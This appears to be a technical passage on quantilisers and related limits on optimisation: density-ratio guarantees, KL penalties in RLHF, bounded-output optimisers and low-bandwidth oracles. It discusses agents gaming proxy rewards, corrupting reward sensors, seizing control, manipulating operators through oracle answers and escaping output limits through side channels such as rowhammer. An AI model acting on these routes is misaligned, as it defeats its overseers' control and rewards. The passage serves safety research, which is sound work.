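Most of the benefit comes from the first two or three bits. After that, each extra bit doubles the hidden loss and adds only a few points to the proxy score. The best q depends on k, which the designer may not know. One way to choose q is to estimate how reliable the proxy is. If the proxy scores were nearly equal, ranking the plans would gain little, and q = 1 would be best.

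The ratio limit also deals with the problem that a satisficer might meet its threshold by building a maximiser. MIRI says this may not be a good way to quantilise. A quantiliser can also build a maximiser, but at most 1/q times as often as π₀ does.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee if the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most k under π₀.

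The first part shows that the maximum density ratio determines the worst case. Take any rule π with a maximum density ratio of t, and let a* be an action that reaches it. Suppose only a* has a hidden cost, c(a*) = k/π₀(a*). The average hidden cost is then k under π₀, as assumed, but π(a*) × k/π₀(a*) = tk under π. So a rule that makes an action t times likelier can have t times the base distribution's hidden cost. If the rule sometimes takes an action that π₀ never takes, its hidden cost has no limit, because the assumption about π₀ doesn't limit that action's cost.

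The second part finds the rule with the highest average proxy utility when no ratio may exceed 1/q, which limits the probability of each action to π₀(a)/q. No rule does better than the quantiliser, which gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until all the probability is used. Any other rule gives some probability to an action while another that scores at least as high is below its limit. Moving probability from the first to the second would raise the average or leave it unchanged.

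Taylor's January 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* connects this result to Goodhart's law. Taylor assumes that the proxy never underestimates true utility and that its average overestimate under π₀ is at most k, then looks for the strategy with the best worst case. The agent can also decline to act, so it quantilises if doing so guarantees positive utility and otherwise does nothing.

The proof assumes the designer knows nothing more about where the errors are. If errors grow quickly towards the top of the ranking, for example, an agent may do better to leave out the highest-scoring actions and sample from those just below them.

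### Why a penalty on unusual actions is not enough

A simpler proposal is to subtract points for unusual actions and then take the action with the best total. The agent would choose the single action that maximises

U(a) + λ log π₀(a)

where λ is a positive number. Since the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, rare actions lose the most points.

This penalty changes nothing in the running example. All 1,024 plans have the same base probability, so they all lose the same number of points, and the agent picks the faulty plan every time, however large λ is. The guarantee depends on how much more often the agent takes an action than a person would, and the penalty doesn't measure this because it depends only on how ordinary the action is. An action that a person takes once in a thousand cases may be quite ordinary, but an agent that always takes it makes it a thousand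 times more likely.

The KL penalty differs from this one by a single term:

KL(π‖π₀) = −(average of log π₀(a) under π) − H(π)

The first term is the penalty on unusual actions. The second subtracts the entropy of π, so the total is lower when an agent spreads its choices. If the agent must choose a single action, the entropy is zero and the second term does not lower the total.

The problem gets worse when actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel. Each exact angle then has a base probability of zero, so choosing one for certain raises its probability by an infinite factor. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that any rule that picks a single action then has unlimited potential losses. This includes the common approach of maximising a weighted sum of a proxy score and a score for imitating people.

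### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent quantilises n choices independently, it can make a particular sequence of actions (1/q)ⁿ times likelier.

Suppose harm occurs only if the agent picks a faulty plan three times in a row. Under π₀, the chance is 1 in 1,024³, or about one in a billion. For a quantiliser with q = 1/16, it is 1 in 64³, or about one in 262,000, which is 4,096 times higher. Over ten choices, the increase could be about a trillionfold. An agent that writes a computer program by quantilising each line could produce a program that people would almost never write, even though each line looked fairly normal.

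The factor doesn't grow this way if the choices are separate and their hidden harms add up. The expected harm from each choice is then at most 1/q times what it would be under π₀, and so is the total. The growing factor is a danger for harms that take several steps to bring about.

The agent can instead quantilise once, over complete sequences of actions. The factor for any sequence is then 1/q, but the agent gains much less. For example, suppose the agent makes 100 independent choices, and the score for each under π₀ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Quantilising each choice with q = 1/16 gives an average total score of about 197. Quantilising the whole sequence with the same q gives only about 20, because the agent has 4 bits for all 100 choices instead of 4 bits for each.

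Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, found an intermediate approach for penalties that depend on which states an agent visits. She uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model with a fixed set of states in which the agent's current state and action determine the chances of each next state. The agent knows these chances and the reward for each state, but each state also has an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The designer has a trusted reference policy, and the only other assumption about the penalties is that they average at most 1 when the agent follows that policy.

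The agent then chooses a policy for the whole process that maximises the worst case of

average reward − η × average penalty

where η sets the weight of the penalty. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. In the worst case, all of the penalty is on the state where Z(s)/Z₀(s) is highest, by the same argument as for a single choice. The agent therefore maximises

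average reward − η × max Z(s)/Z₀(s)

Kosoy calls the result a quantilal policy. The limit now applies to the share of time the agent spends in each state, so it doesn't multiply at each step. If the reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time in some state and the maximum ratio is 4, the agent spends at most 4 per cent of its time there, however long it runs.

A quantilal policy is generally not a random choice from a top fraction, because the agent can't divide its time among the states however it likes. Like an ordinary optimal policy, it doesn't have to depend on past states, or on the time if the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor each step. But it may have to choose actions at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never has to do. Linear programming can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, so quantilising isn't fundamentally harder than maximising here.

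All this works because the penalty is defined on individual states. If harm depends on a sequence of events, the designer must include the relevant history in each state's description, which can increase the number of states enormously. The reference policy must also at least occasionally visit every state the agent is meant to use.

### When the proxy leaves out benefits

Taylor's theorems assume that the proxy can only overestimate true utility, but it might also underestimate it by leaving out benefits. A skilled nurse, for example, does many useful things that no performance score records.

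Carey studies this with a "robust reward problem", in which the agent has a proxy U and a set of human demonstrations that serve as the base distribution. True utility is U plus an unknown hidden reward, which may be positive or negative but averages at least −k over the demonstrations. This assumes that if a teacher leaves something important out of the instructions, the demonstrations show it. The rule with the best guaranteed true utility depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can be.

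| Limits on the hidden reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantiliser | Quantiliser's average U − k/q − (1/q − 1)c |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximiser or imitator, whichever has the better guarantee | Highest U − c for the maximiser, average U under π₀ − k for the imitator |
| None | Imitator | Average U under π₀ − k |

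An imitator here is an agent that follows π₀ exactly.

When c is zero, the top row is Taylor's original guarantee, but the guarantee weakens quickly as c rises. With k = 1 and q = 1/16, the guaranteed true utility is 16 below the average proxy utility if there are no hidden benefits, and 166 below it if hidden benefits can reach 10. This happens because the hidden benefits of ordinary actions can offset the hidden harms of rare ones in the average. If nearly every demonstrated action has a hidden benefit of 10, a rare action can be extremely harmful while the average stays above −1, and the quantiliser may take that action 16 times as often as it occurs in the demonstrations.

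When hidden harms have a limit, c, but hidden benefits don't, a quantiliser is never the best choice. All the hidden benefits might be on actions below its threshold, and they could be large enough to offset a loss of c on every action above it. The quantiliser would then lose c every time. A maximiser would do better because it faces the same loss but has a higher proxy score. In the example with evenly spaced scores, where a hidden loss can reach 1,000, the maximiser's guarantee is 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the imitator's is 49, so imitation would be better.

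If hidden harms and benefits can be of any size, any departure from π₀ can be disastrous. A rule that differs from π₀ must take some action more often and another less often. Suppose the action it takes more often has an enormous hidden harm, and the action it takes less often has a hidden benefit just large enough to balance that harm under π₀. The demonstrations then look good on average, but the new rule's losses can be arbitrarily large.

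Which row applies depends on the task. An agent with wide freedom to act in the world could do great good or great harm that nobody included in its score, which suggests the bottom row. A narrow task fits Taylor's assumption better, provided that people can express everything important in either the score or the demonstrations. Doing somewhat better than people must also be enough for the task, since a quantiliser with a moderate q never goes far beyond them.

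### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an optimiser could exploit.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must reach a finish line on one of the hills. The true score falls by one at each time step, so finishing sooner scores higher, but the proxy rewards the car for being far to the right. A maximiser learned to stay on the right-hand hill without finishing. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations by playing the game himself.

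Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that is meant to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward at the ankle. People who made the robot hop well tended to lean it forward, but the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The dataset had 3,835 demonstrations, although the reported contributions of Carey (1,462) and a student volunteer (2,273) add up to 3,735.

In Video Pinball, an Atari game, a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The proxy was the game's own score, and the true score was that score minus a penalty for time spent on this trick. The maximiser learned the trick. The 380 demonstrations came from a public dataset of human play.

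To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. The imitator learned from all the demonstrations. The method description gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the plots show results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The plotted values appear to be the ones used, since the discussion of the results also refers to q = 0.01.

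The quantilisers had higher true scores than the maximiser in all three tasks. But the imitator beat the maximiser too, so it is the more useful baseline. Only the Hopper quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

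The results don't follow the theory closely either. Of the three environments, Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because its hidden reward can never be positive. Yet quantilisation helped most in Hopper, where the hidden reward has no limit. Good hopping and forward lean were correlated in the demonstrations, so selecting for lean also selected for skill.

A shortage of data may partly explain this. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 learns from about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very few for a neural network. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the distribution the theorems describe. In Hopper, the agent also moved each joint by the average of the network's predictions instead of picking a movement at random, so it wasn't sampling as a quantiliser should. The experiments therefore test a practical method inspired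 by quantilisers more than the guarantee itself.

### Quantilising with a corrupted reward

A robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* to show how observed reward can differ from true reward. Their quantilising agent has no demonstrations to start from. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In effect, the base distribution is uniform over states, and the cut-off is a fixed score instead of a fixed fraction.

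To get a guarantee, they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and that at most m of the N states are corrupt. They also assume that good states are common: for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a reward of δ or more. The pool then contains at least (1 − δ)N states. In the worst case m of them are worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

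δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². With one corrupt state in 1,024, as in the running example, the best threshold is 31/32 and the average true reward is at least 0.938. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises its observed reward can end up with almost no true reward. So can an agent that accounts for possible corruption and maximises its estimate of the true reward, because it may settle on one state that is corrupt.

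Randomness helps here because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues note that choosing at random would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

The kind of randomness matters too. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state with a reward just under 1. Every other action leads to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that mostly takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because nearly every action leads there. A quantiliser with a uniform base distribution over actions would fail as well. The quantilising agent in the example gets the good state half the time because its designers chose to have it sample over the two states instead.

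They tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Each version of the grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Its softmax version chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, but doesn't always choose the highest. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

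| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilising agent did better in every case, but its results varied widely between runs because each depends on which tile the agent picks. All three thresholds select only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. Choosing evenly among them would give about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these figures, but with one goal the two higher thresholds gave far less than 0.45, which is unlikely to be chance over 100 runs. The simulated agent must have chosen the corrupt tile more often than the definition allows.

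Most agents can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward. Sampling from high-scoring policies instead doesn't solve this, because many policies might get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that samples among policies drawing on separate sets of states, but they say that it needs too much data and computation to be practical. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored about 20 per cent more by circling a lagoon than by winning. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser could accept the lower score and choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

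### How quantilisers fail

Even a valid guarantee can be useless if the pool contains the wrong actions. Stuart Armstrong describes three ways for this to happen, by imagining each action as a point on a plot of proxy score against hidden cost:

- The fraction is too large. Most of the pool is mediocre, so the agent does little better than π₀.
- The fraction is too small. Only the extreme actions remain, and they all have high hidden costs.
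- The proxy is too poor. High scores always come with high hidden costs, so no value of q works.

With evenly spaced scores, the running example shows the first two. The average true utility is 49 at q = 1 and −900 at q = 1/1,024. A value of q between these does well because many plans in the example are harmless and score well. If the 64 highest-scoring plans were all faulty, the base distribution would have an average hidden cost of 62.5, and a quantiliser with q = 1/16 would lose 1,000 every time. The guarantee would still hold, since 1,000 is 16 times 62.5.

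Armstrong considered choosing at random among all actions that score within a few per cent of the maximum. This avoids a pool of mediocre actions but makes it more likely that every action in the pool is extreme. He also suggested arranging the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan exists. For example, a designer could ask for one paperclip, cap the score at one, and leave machinery for making it within the agent's reach. If one safe plan earns nearly the full score, many similar plans probably do too, and they would fill much of the pool. The designer would have to judge correctly that the plan is safe, which is easier for one paperclip than for most things people want done.

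### Dependence on the base distribution

The guarantee is relative to π₀. If ordinary behaviour does serious harm one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1/1,000 may do it one time in a thousand. This is a problem if people's rare mistakes are catastrophic, or if people already exploit the proxy. A school that hires at random from the best tenth of teachers by exam results will do well if most teachers teach properly, but not if most coach pupils for the exam and neglect everything else.

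The base distribution is also hard to obtain. A very accurate model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would give a wider range of actions, but some of that variety would come from the model's mistakes. People could deliberately randomise their actions to widen the range, though it isn't clear how they should do this. Another suggestion is to construct π₀ directly and give lower probability to actions with a larger estimated impact, but the quantiliser's safety then depends on that estimate.

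Using a uniform distribution over possible outcomes as the base distribution avoids modelling people, but there is no reason to think it is safe. Suppose 90 of 100 possible outcomes require an agent to stay in control of its surroundings. If its goal ranks the outcomes at random, about nine of the top ten will also require control. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* applies its analysis to quantilisers with a uniform base distribution as well as to ordinary maximisers.

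Some critics argue that the problem is conflicting goals, not maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still find that stopping people from interfering is the surest way to get them. MIRI replies that a quantiliser is less likely to seize resources if π₀ makes such behaviour very rare. This works for harms that people almost never commit, and only while q is much larger than the probability of the harm under π₀.

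Taylor's optimality theorem is the best reply to these objections. If a designer knows only that the base distribution has a low average hidden cost, no other rule can gain more proxy utility than a quantiliser for the same worst-case cost. To do better, the designer has to learn more about the errors or find a safer π₀. Taylor also considered limiting an agent's impact only in a chosen domain, so that it could still have large effects elsewhere, but the designer would have to specify that domain correctly.

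An agent can approximate a quantiliser by drawing about 1/q candidates from π₀ and keeping the best. *Quantilization*, an index page on LessWrong, nevertheless describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a design to build. One critic called the idea a failure, arguing that a quantiliser is much the same as a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits.

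## Optimisers restricted to n bits of output

The critic is itaibn0, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, whose post of November 2021 appears in the *Quantilization* index as "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output". itaibn0 imagines an agent that always finds the best strategy open to it but has to write that strategy in n bits. The claim is that this agent performs about as well, on any goal, as a quantiliser with q = 2^(−n). More exactly, there is a constant c, which depends on neither n nor the goal, such that

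- a quantiliser with q = 2^(−n−c) does at least as well as a perfect optimiser with n bits
- a perfect optimiser with n + c bits does at least as well as a quantiliser with q = 2^(−n)

If this is right, sampling from the best ordinary actions and forcing an optimiser's output through a narrow channel are nearly the same limit.

### Short strategies are already common

Suppose the optimiser sends a string of at most n bits to a machine that carries it out. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 such strings, counting the empty one, so n = 3 gives 15. If π₀ is uniform over these strings, each has a probability above 2^(−n−1). The best string alone then fills the top 2^(−n−1) of the distribution, so a quantiliser with q = 2^(−n−1) must choose it or another that scores just as well.

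A uniform π₀ no longer works for most agents, because they also have long strategies available. If π₀ is uniform over 1,000-bit strings, every strategy has probability 2^(−1,000), including one that a programmer could describe in 10 bits. itaibn0 therefore assumes that π₀ gives higher probability to short strategies, much as some theoretical predictors give higher probability to simple hypotheses. A prefix-free code, in which no complete program is the beginning of another, has this effect, because a machine that reads coin tosses until it has a complete program will run any particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n).

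Let s* be the best strategy that the optimiser can write in n bits, and suppose s* has probability at least 2^(−n−c) under π₀. The c bits allow for differences between the optimiser's language and the language on which π₀ is based. Strategies at least as good as s* then have a total probability of at least 2^(−n−c) under π₀, so a quantiliser with q = 2^(−n−c) samples only from them.

When a commenter asked about the base distribution, itaibn0 replied that the argument only needs about one random strategy in 2ⁿ to carry out any given n-bit strategy. This doesn't require a formal code. In some random sequences of movements, the agent might begin by typing a short program into another computer and then switching itself off, so the rest of the sequence makes no difference.

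### A short index can find a good strategy

The other half of the argument resembles an old way of sending messages, in which two people who own the same edition of a book send each other positions in the text. The list of positions can be much shorter than the passages it points to. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) uses this comparison to introduce a family of compression methods in which a list of random samples replaces the book. Sender and receiver each generate the same list by running the same pseudo-random number generator from the same starting number, so neither has to transmit it.

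In itaibn0's argument, the list contains strategies drawn from π₀. About one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2^(−n) fraction, so the optimiser only has to send the position of such an entry. The chance that none of the first 8 × 2ⁿ entries qualifies is less than 1 in 2,900, and a position in a list of that length takes n + 3 bits. The message must also include instructions for generating the list and carrying out the chosen entry, but their length is the same for every n.

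This step of the argument needs a rich encoding. The optimiser's language must be able to express "run this generator and carry out entry m", or the environment must contain a computer that the agent can program. An agent that can only press one of 16 buttons cannot send such an instruction.

The first qualifying entry is a random draw from the top 2^(−n) of π₀, which is what a quantiliser produces. An optimiser that sends that entry's position therefore does as well as the quantiliser on average over possible lists, and it may do better by picking a later entry.

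Flamich and Gündüz analyse the same procedure for any chosen distribution π. The sender works through the list and accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to π/π₀. The average position of the first acceptance equals the maximum density ratio, which is 2ⁿ for this quantiliser. Their code for the position must also show where the number ends, so it takes more than n bits. Its average length is at most about 9.6 bits for n = 4 and about 114 bits for n = 100. itaibn0 acknowledges that keeping the overhead constant rather than logarithmic takes some care with the encoding.

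The equivalence ignores the computation needed to search the list, which grows exponentially with the KL divergence, as it does for an agent that deliberates by trial and error. *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (Agustsson and Theis, 2020) proves that no method can avoid this growth for arbitrary distributions, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The search covers about 16 candidates at 4 bits and about 10³⁰ at 100 bits. A perfect optimiser is assumed to search without using any computation, which a real one could not do.

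### The counting bound

Suppose a designer draws 2ⁿ options from π₀ and lets the optimiser name one of them. Let ε be the probability under π₀ of some harmful event, such as choosing a faulty plan. The optimiser can cause the event only if at least one option on the list would cause it, so

chance of harm ≤ chance that the list contains a harmful option ≤ 2ⁿ × ε

The last step adds up the chances for the separate options. In the running example, 4 bits give the optimiser 16 plans, and the probability that the faulty plan is among them is at most 16/1,024, or about 1.6 per cent. The expected loss is at most 15.6, the same as for a quantiliser with q = 1/16. With 10 bits the bound reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the risk.

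The same limit applies to hidden costs. The cost of the chosen option can't exceed the total cost of all the options on the list, which averages 2ⁿ times the expected cost under π₀. A quantiliser's guarantee has the same factor, because 1/q = 2ⁿ.

The derivation doesn't use the optimiser's goal, so the bound holds even for an agent that is trying to cause harm. A designer can also impose a limit on output from outside. This is an advantage over a quantiliser, whose guarantee depends on the agent choosing at random from the top fraction, which an uncooperative agent might not do.

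But the designer has to control the list. If the optimiser can also pick the generator's starting number from 64 possibilities, it has 6 extra bits, and the bound in the running example rises from 1.6 per cent to 100 per cent. How often the designer draws a new list also matters. With a fresh list for every decision, an optimiser with 4 bits chooses the faulty plan about once in 64 decisions. If the designer reuses one list, there is a 1.6 per cent chance that the optimiser picks the faulty plan every time, and otherwise the plan is never available.

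The constant c, which the equivalence treats as unimportant, can also make a large difference to safety. If the proxy scores of the 1,024 plans are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, the best of 16 random plans averages about 94, compared with 97 for the quantiliser. A fifth bit raises the optimiser's average to 97 as well, but doubles the chance of choosing the faulty plan to 3.1 per cent. An extra 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary computer text, multiplies the bound by about a million.

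In the running example, the most useful budgets were two to four bits, fewer than any program that generates a list would need. The equivalence therefore has little relevance to quantilisers with small budgets, unless the receiver already has the list.

### Whether quantilisers fail as a result

itaibn0 calls quantilisers a failure because people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI system by restricting its input and output, and had generally found this unsatisfactory.

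A common complaint about restricted outputs is that an output narrow enough to be safe may be too narrow to be useful. For example, a system might be allowed only to submit proofs of theorems chosen by its operators to a simple checking program, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. This may well be safe if the checker is secure, but learning that a particular theorem is provable would seldom solve the problems people might want a very capable AI system to solve.

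The best reply in the comments is that a quantiliser's usefulness depends on the base distribution. For a humanoid robot meant to make coffee, almost all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor. A quantiliser over such commands would need an extremely small q to do anything useful, and the guarantee would then be worthless. Suppose instead that people operate the robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time. A quantiliser that samples from the best quarter of their attempts would do better than they do, with a budget of only 2 bits.

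The commenter describes this quantiliser as technically equivalent to an imitator of humans whose random seed comes from a superintelligent system that can output only 2 bits. The seed is a starting number that determines which of a person's possible actions the imitator takes, and 2 bits allow a choice among four seeds. If each attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of the four seeds leads to success 15 times in 16. The quantiliser would succeed every time if its model of people were accurate and its score ranked successes above failures. If people do something dangerous with the robot once in a million attempts, neither system does so more than four times in a million.

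The commenter notes that the two descriptions may still differ in practice. A superintelligent system confined to 2 bits might look for an output channel that the designer did not count, and that the counting bound therefore does not cover. One example is rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

This reply defeats the general conclusion. The equivalence is between an n-bit optimiser and a quantiliser whose base distribution favours short programs, so the harm that quantiliser may do depends on how short the harmful programs are. Taylor proposed using human behaviour as the base distribution instead. A harmful action with a short description can be extremely rare in that distribution, in which case the same number of bits gives much more protection.

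### How a few bits can have large effects

In Britain, a caller can summon a fire engine by dialling three digits, which takes about 10 bits. The caller only has to select this response. The telephone network, the fire service and its training supply the rest, so the caller doesn't need to describe how to build a fire engine or find the fire. A password lock works the same way.

The number of bits needed therefore depends on what the receiver already has. A random three-digit number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the emergency number, so a budget of 10 bits is enough to dial it every time. Random movements of a robot's fingers would almost never dial it, and a 10-bit budget would barely change that. The same budget is much stricter for the robot, which a designer could miss by counting only the length of the message.

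A more serious difficulty is that an instruction to search for the highest-scoring strategy and carry it out could be short, because its length doesn't depend on the length of the strategy it finds. If that instruction takes m bits, a base distribution that favours short programs gives it a probability of about 2^(−m). An optimiser with m bits can then choose it every time, and the limit no longer restricts the strategy that the instruction finds. The machine would still need enough computing power to complete the search, but the limit on bits doesn't restrict computing power.

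A poorly chosen list causes the same problem at any size. If a designer offers the 16 plans with the highest proxy scores instead of 16 random ones, the faulty plan is certain to be on the list, and the optimiser needs only 4 bits to pick it.

### Oracles that choose from a short list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a low-bandwidth oracle whose output is limited in this way. An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions, but a very capable one might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. The low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of permitted answers, which in the most extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". A list of 2ⁿ answers limits each answer to n bits.

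The safety of this design comes from the contents of the list, not from a random draw. The designers try to exclude every answer that could help the system escape their control. One approach is to estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. The size of the list still matters, because each extra bit doubles the number of answers that have to be safe. If each answer has a probability of at most ε of being harmful, the probability that the list contains a harmful one is again at most 2ⁿ × ε.

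Answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Two 5-bit messages can be combined in 1,024 ways, but the designers may have judged only the 32 individual messages safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the operators to check and reward each answer before asking the next question. The reward must also depend on that answer alone, so that the oracle has no reason to spread a plan over several answers.

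An oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers can still change the outcome it predicts. If it names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy those shares and make the prediction come true. *Contest*, an appeal for good questions to put to an oracle, accepts this risk, arguing that a short list leaves little room for manipulation. A short list gives more protection when the best answer to the question stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

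## Kullback–Leibler penalties in reinforcement learning

A language model can write far more responses than a designer could list and check, so developers limit how far training may change the probabilities of responses instead of restricting the responses themselves. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from an earlier version, which acts as π₀.

### Training on a learned reward

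Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model already trained to predict text and imitate good responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. This score is the proxy utility U. Finally, the first model, called the policy, writes many responses, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

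The policy can also learn to write responses that the reward model overrates. For this reason, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers typically maximise a penalised score, averaged over prompts:

average U under π − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Many papers write β for the weight that is 1/β here.

A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. The trainer can therefore apply the penalty at each token, although the reward usually arrives only at the end. If the policy writes a token with probability 0.6 and π₀ would have written it with probability 0.3, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69 nats, times 1/β. If the token is less likely under the policy than under π₀, the penalty is negative. Small differences add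 up over a long response, so an average of 0.1 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 500 tokens.

The ideal solution, which real training only approximates, is the exponential rule with a fixed prior. This rule multiplies the odds of a response by e^β for each extra unit of reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that a hard cap on the divergence leads to the same form, with β chosen so that the policy just reaches the cap.

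### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

With the exponential rule, the penalised score equals (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of e^(βU) under π₀, and no other distribution can score higher. This is true of any score, so it also gives a bound. For β = 1 and any quantity f,

average f under π ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log(average of e^f under π₀)

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every π, however the optimiser found it, and f can be a quantity the designer cannot measure, such as a hidden harm.

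Now let X be a quantity with mean μ under π₀. X is sub-Gaussian with spread σ if the average of e^(t(X − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. Roughly, its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Putting f = t(X − μ) into the inequality and dividing by a positive t gives

rise in average X ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2KL)/σ, and then

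rise in average X ≤ σ√(2KL)

with the divergence in nats. A budget of 2 nats allows a rise of 2σ, and 8 nats allow 4σ, so doubling the permitted rise takes four times the budget. A normally distributed quantity can reach the limit exactly, because shifting a normal distribution by m standard deviations costs m²/2 nats.

The spread σ can be larger than the standard deviation. In the running example, the hidden cost has a standard deviation of about 31 under π₀. Using that as σ with 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, would give a maximum rise of about 74, but a loss of 1,000 is much too extreme for a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 268, which gives a maximum rise of 632. Some quantities have tails so heavy that no σ is large enough.

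Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler bound for quantities with a limited range. The probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2), so the average of a quantity whose range has width w changes by at most w√(KL/2). In the running example, where the hidden cost lies between 0 and 1,000, a budget of 0.01 nats lets the average cost rise by at most 71. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1,000 and is useless. Mroueh also notes that reward models usually have no built-in maximum or minimum score, so the assumption of a limited range seldom fits them.

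For a rare event B, such as choosing a faulty plan, let f equal log(1/π₀(B)) when B happens and zero otherwise. The average of e^f under π₀ is then 1 + (1 − π₀(B)), which is less than 2. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality becomes

π(B) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/π₀(B))

In bits, log 2 is 1. In the running example, log₂(1/π₀(B)) is 10, so with a 4-bit budget the faulty plan's probability is at most (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5.

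An optimiser can come very close to this. If the faulty plan has the highest proxy score and the other 1,023 plans are tied, the exponential rule with a 4-bit budget chooses the faulty plan half the time, so the expected loss is 500.

| Budget | Limit from the inequality | Highest possible chance of the faulty plan | Expected loss | Expected loss with the same cap on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
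| 1 bit | 20% | 16% | 164 | 2.0 |
| 2 bits | 30% | 29% | 286 | 3.9 |
| 4 bits | 50% | 50% | 500 | 15.6 |
| 6 bits | 70% | 69% | 689 | 62.5 |

Making the event rarer under π₀ helps little, because only the logarithm of its probability enters the bound. With the same 4 bits, an event that π₀ produces once in a million cases can still happen about 24 per cent of the time, and one produced once in a trillion cases about 11 per cent of the time.

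The worst case occurs only when the proxy rates the faulty plan far above every other plan. If the scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, the exponential rule, with its 4 bits, spreads probability over many plans near the top. The faulty plan then has a probability of about 4 per cent and the expected loss is about 42, still more than twice the quantiliser's 15.6.

### Counting information about the errors

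In statistics, Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a related bound for analysts who look at their data before deciding what to report. Suppose an analyst calculates m estimates, each with a sub-Gaussian error of spread σ, and picks one of them. Let T be the choice and φ the full set of estimates. Then

average error of the chosen estimate ≤ σ√(2 I(T; φ))

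By the previous argument, learning that the analyst chose a particular estimate can raise that estimate's average error by at most σ√(2KL), where KL is the divergence of the error's new distribution from its old one. The average of these divergences over all possible choices is at most the mutual information between the choice and the estimates.

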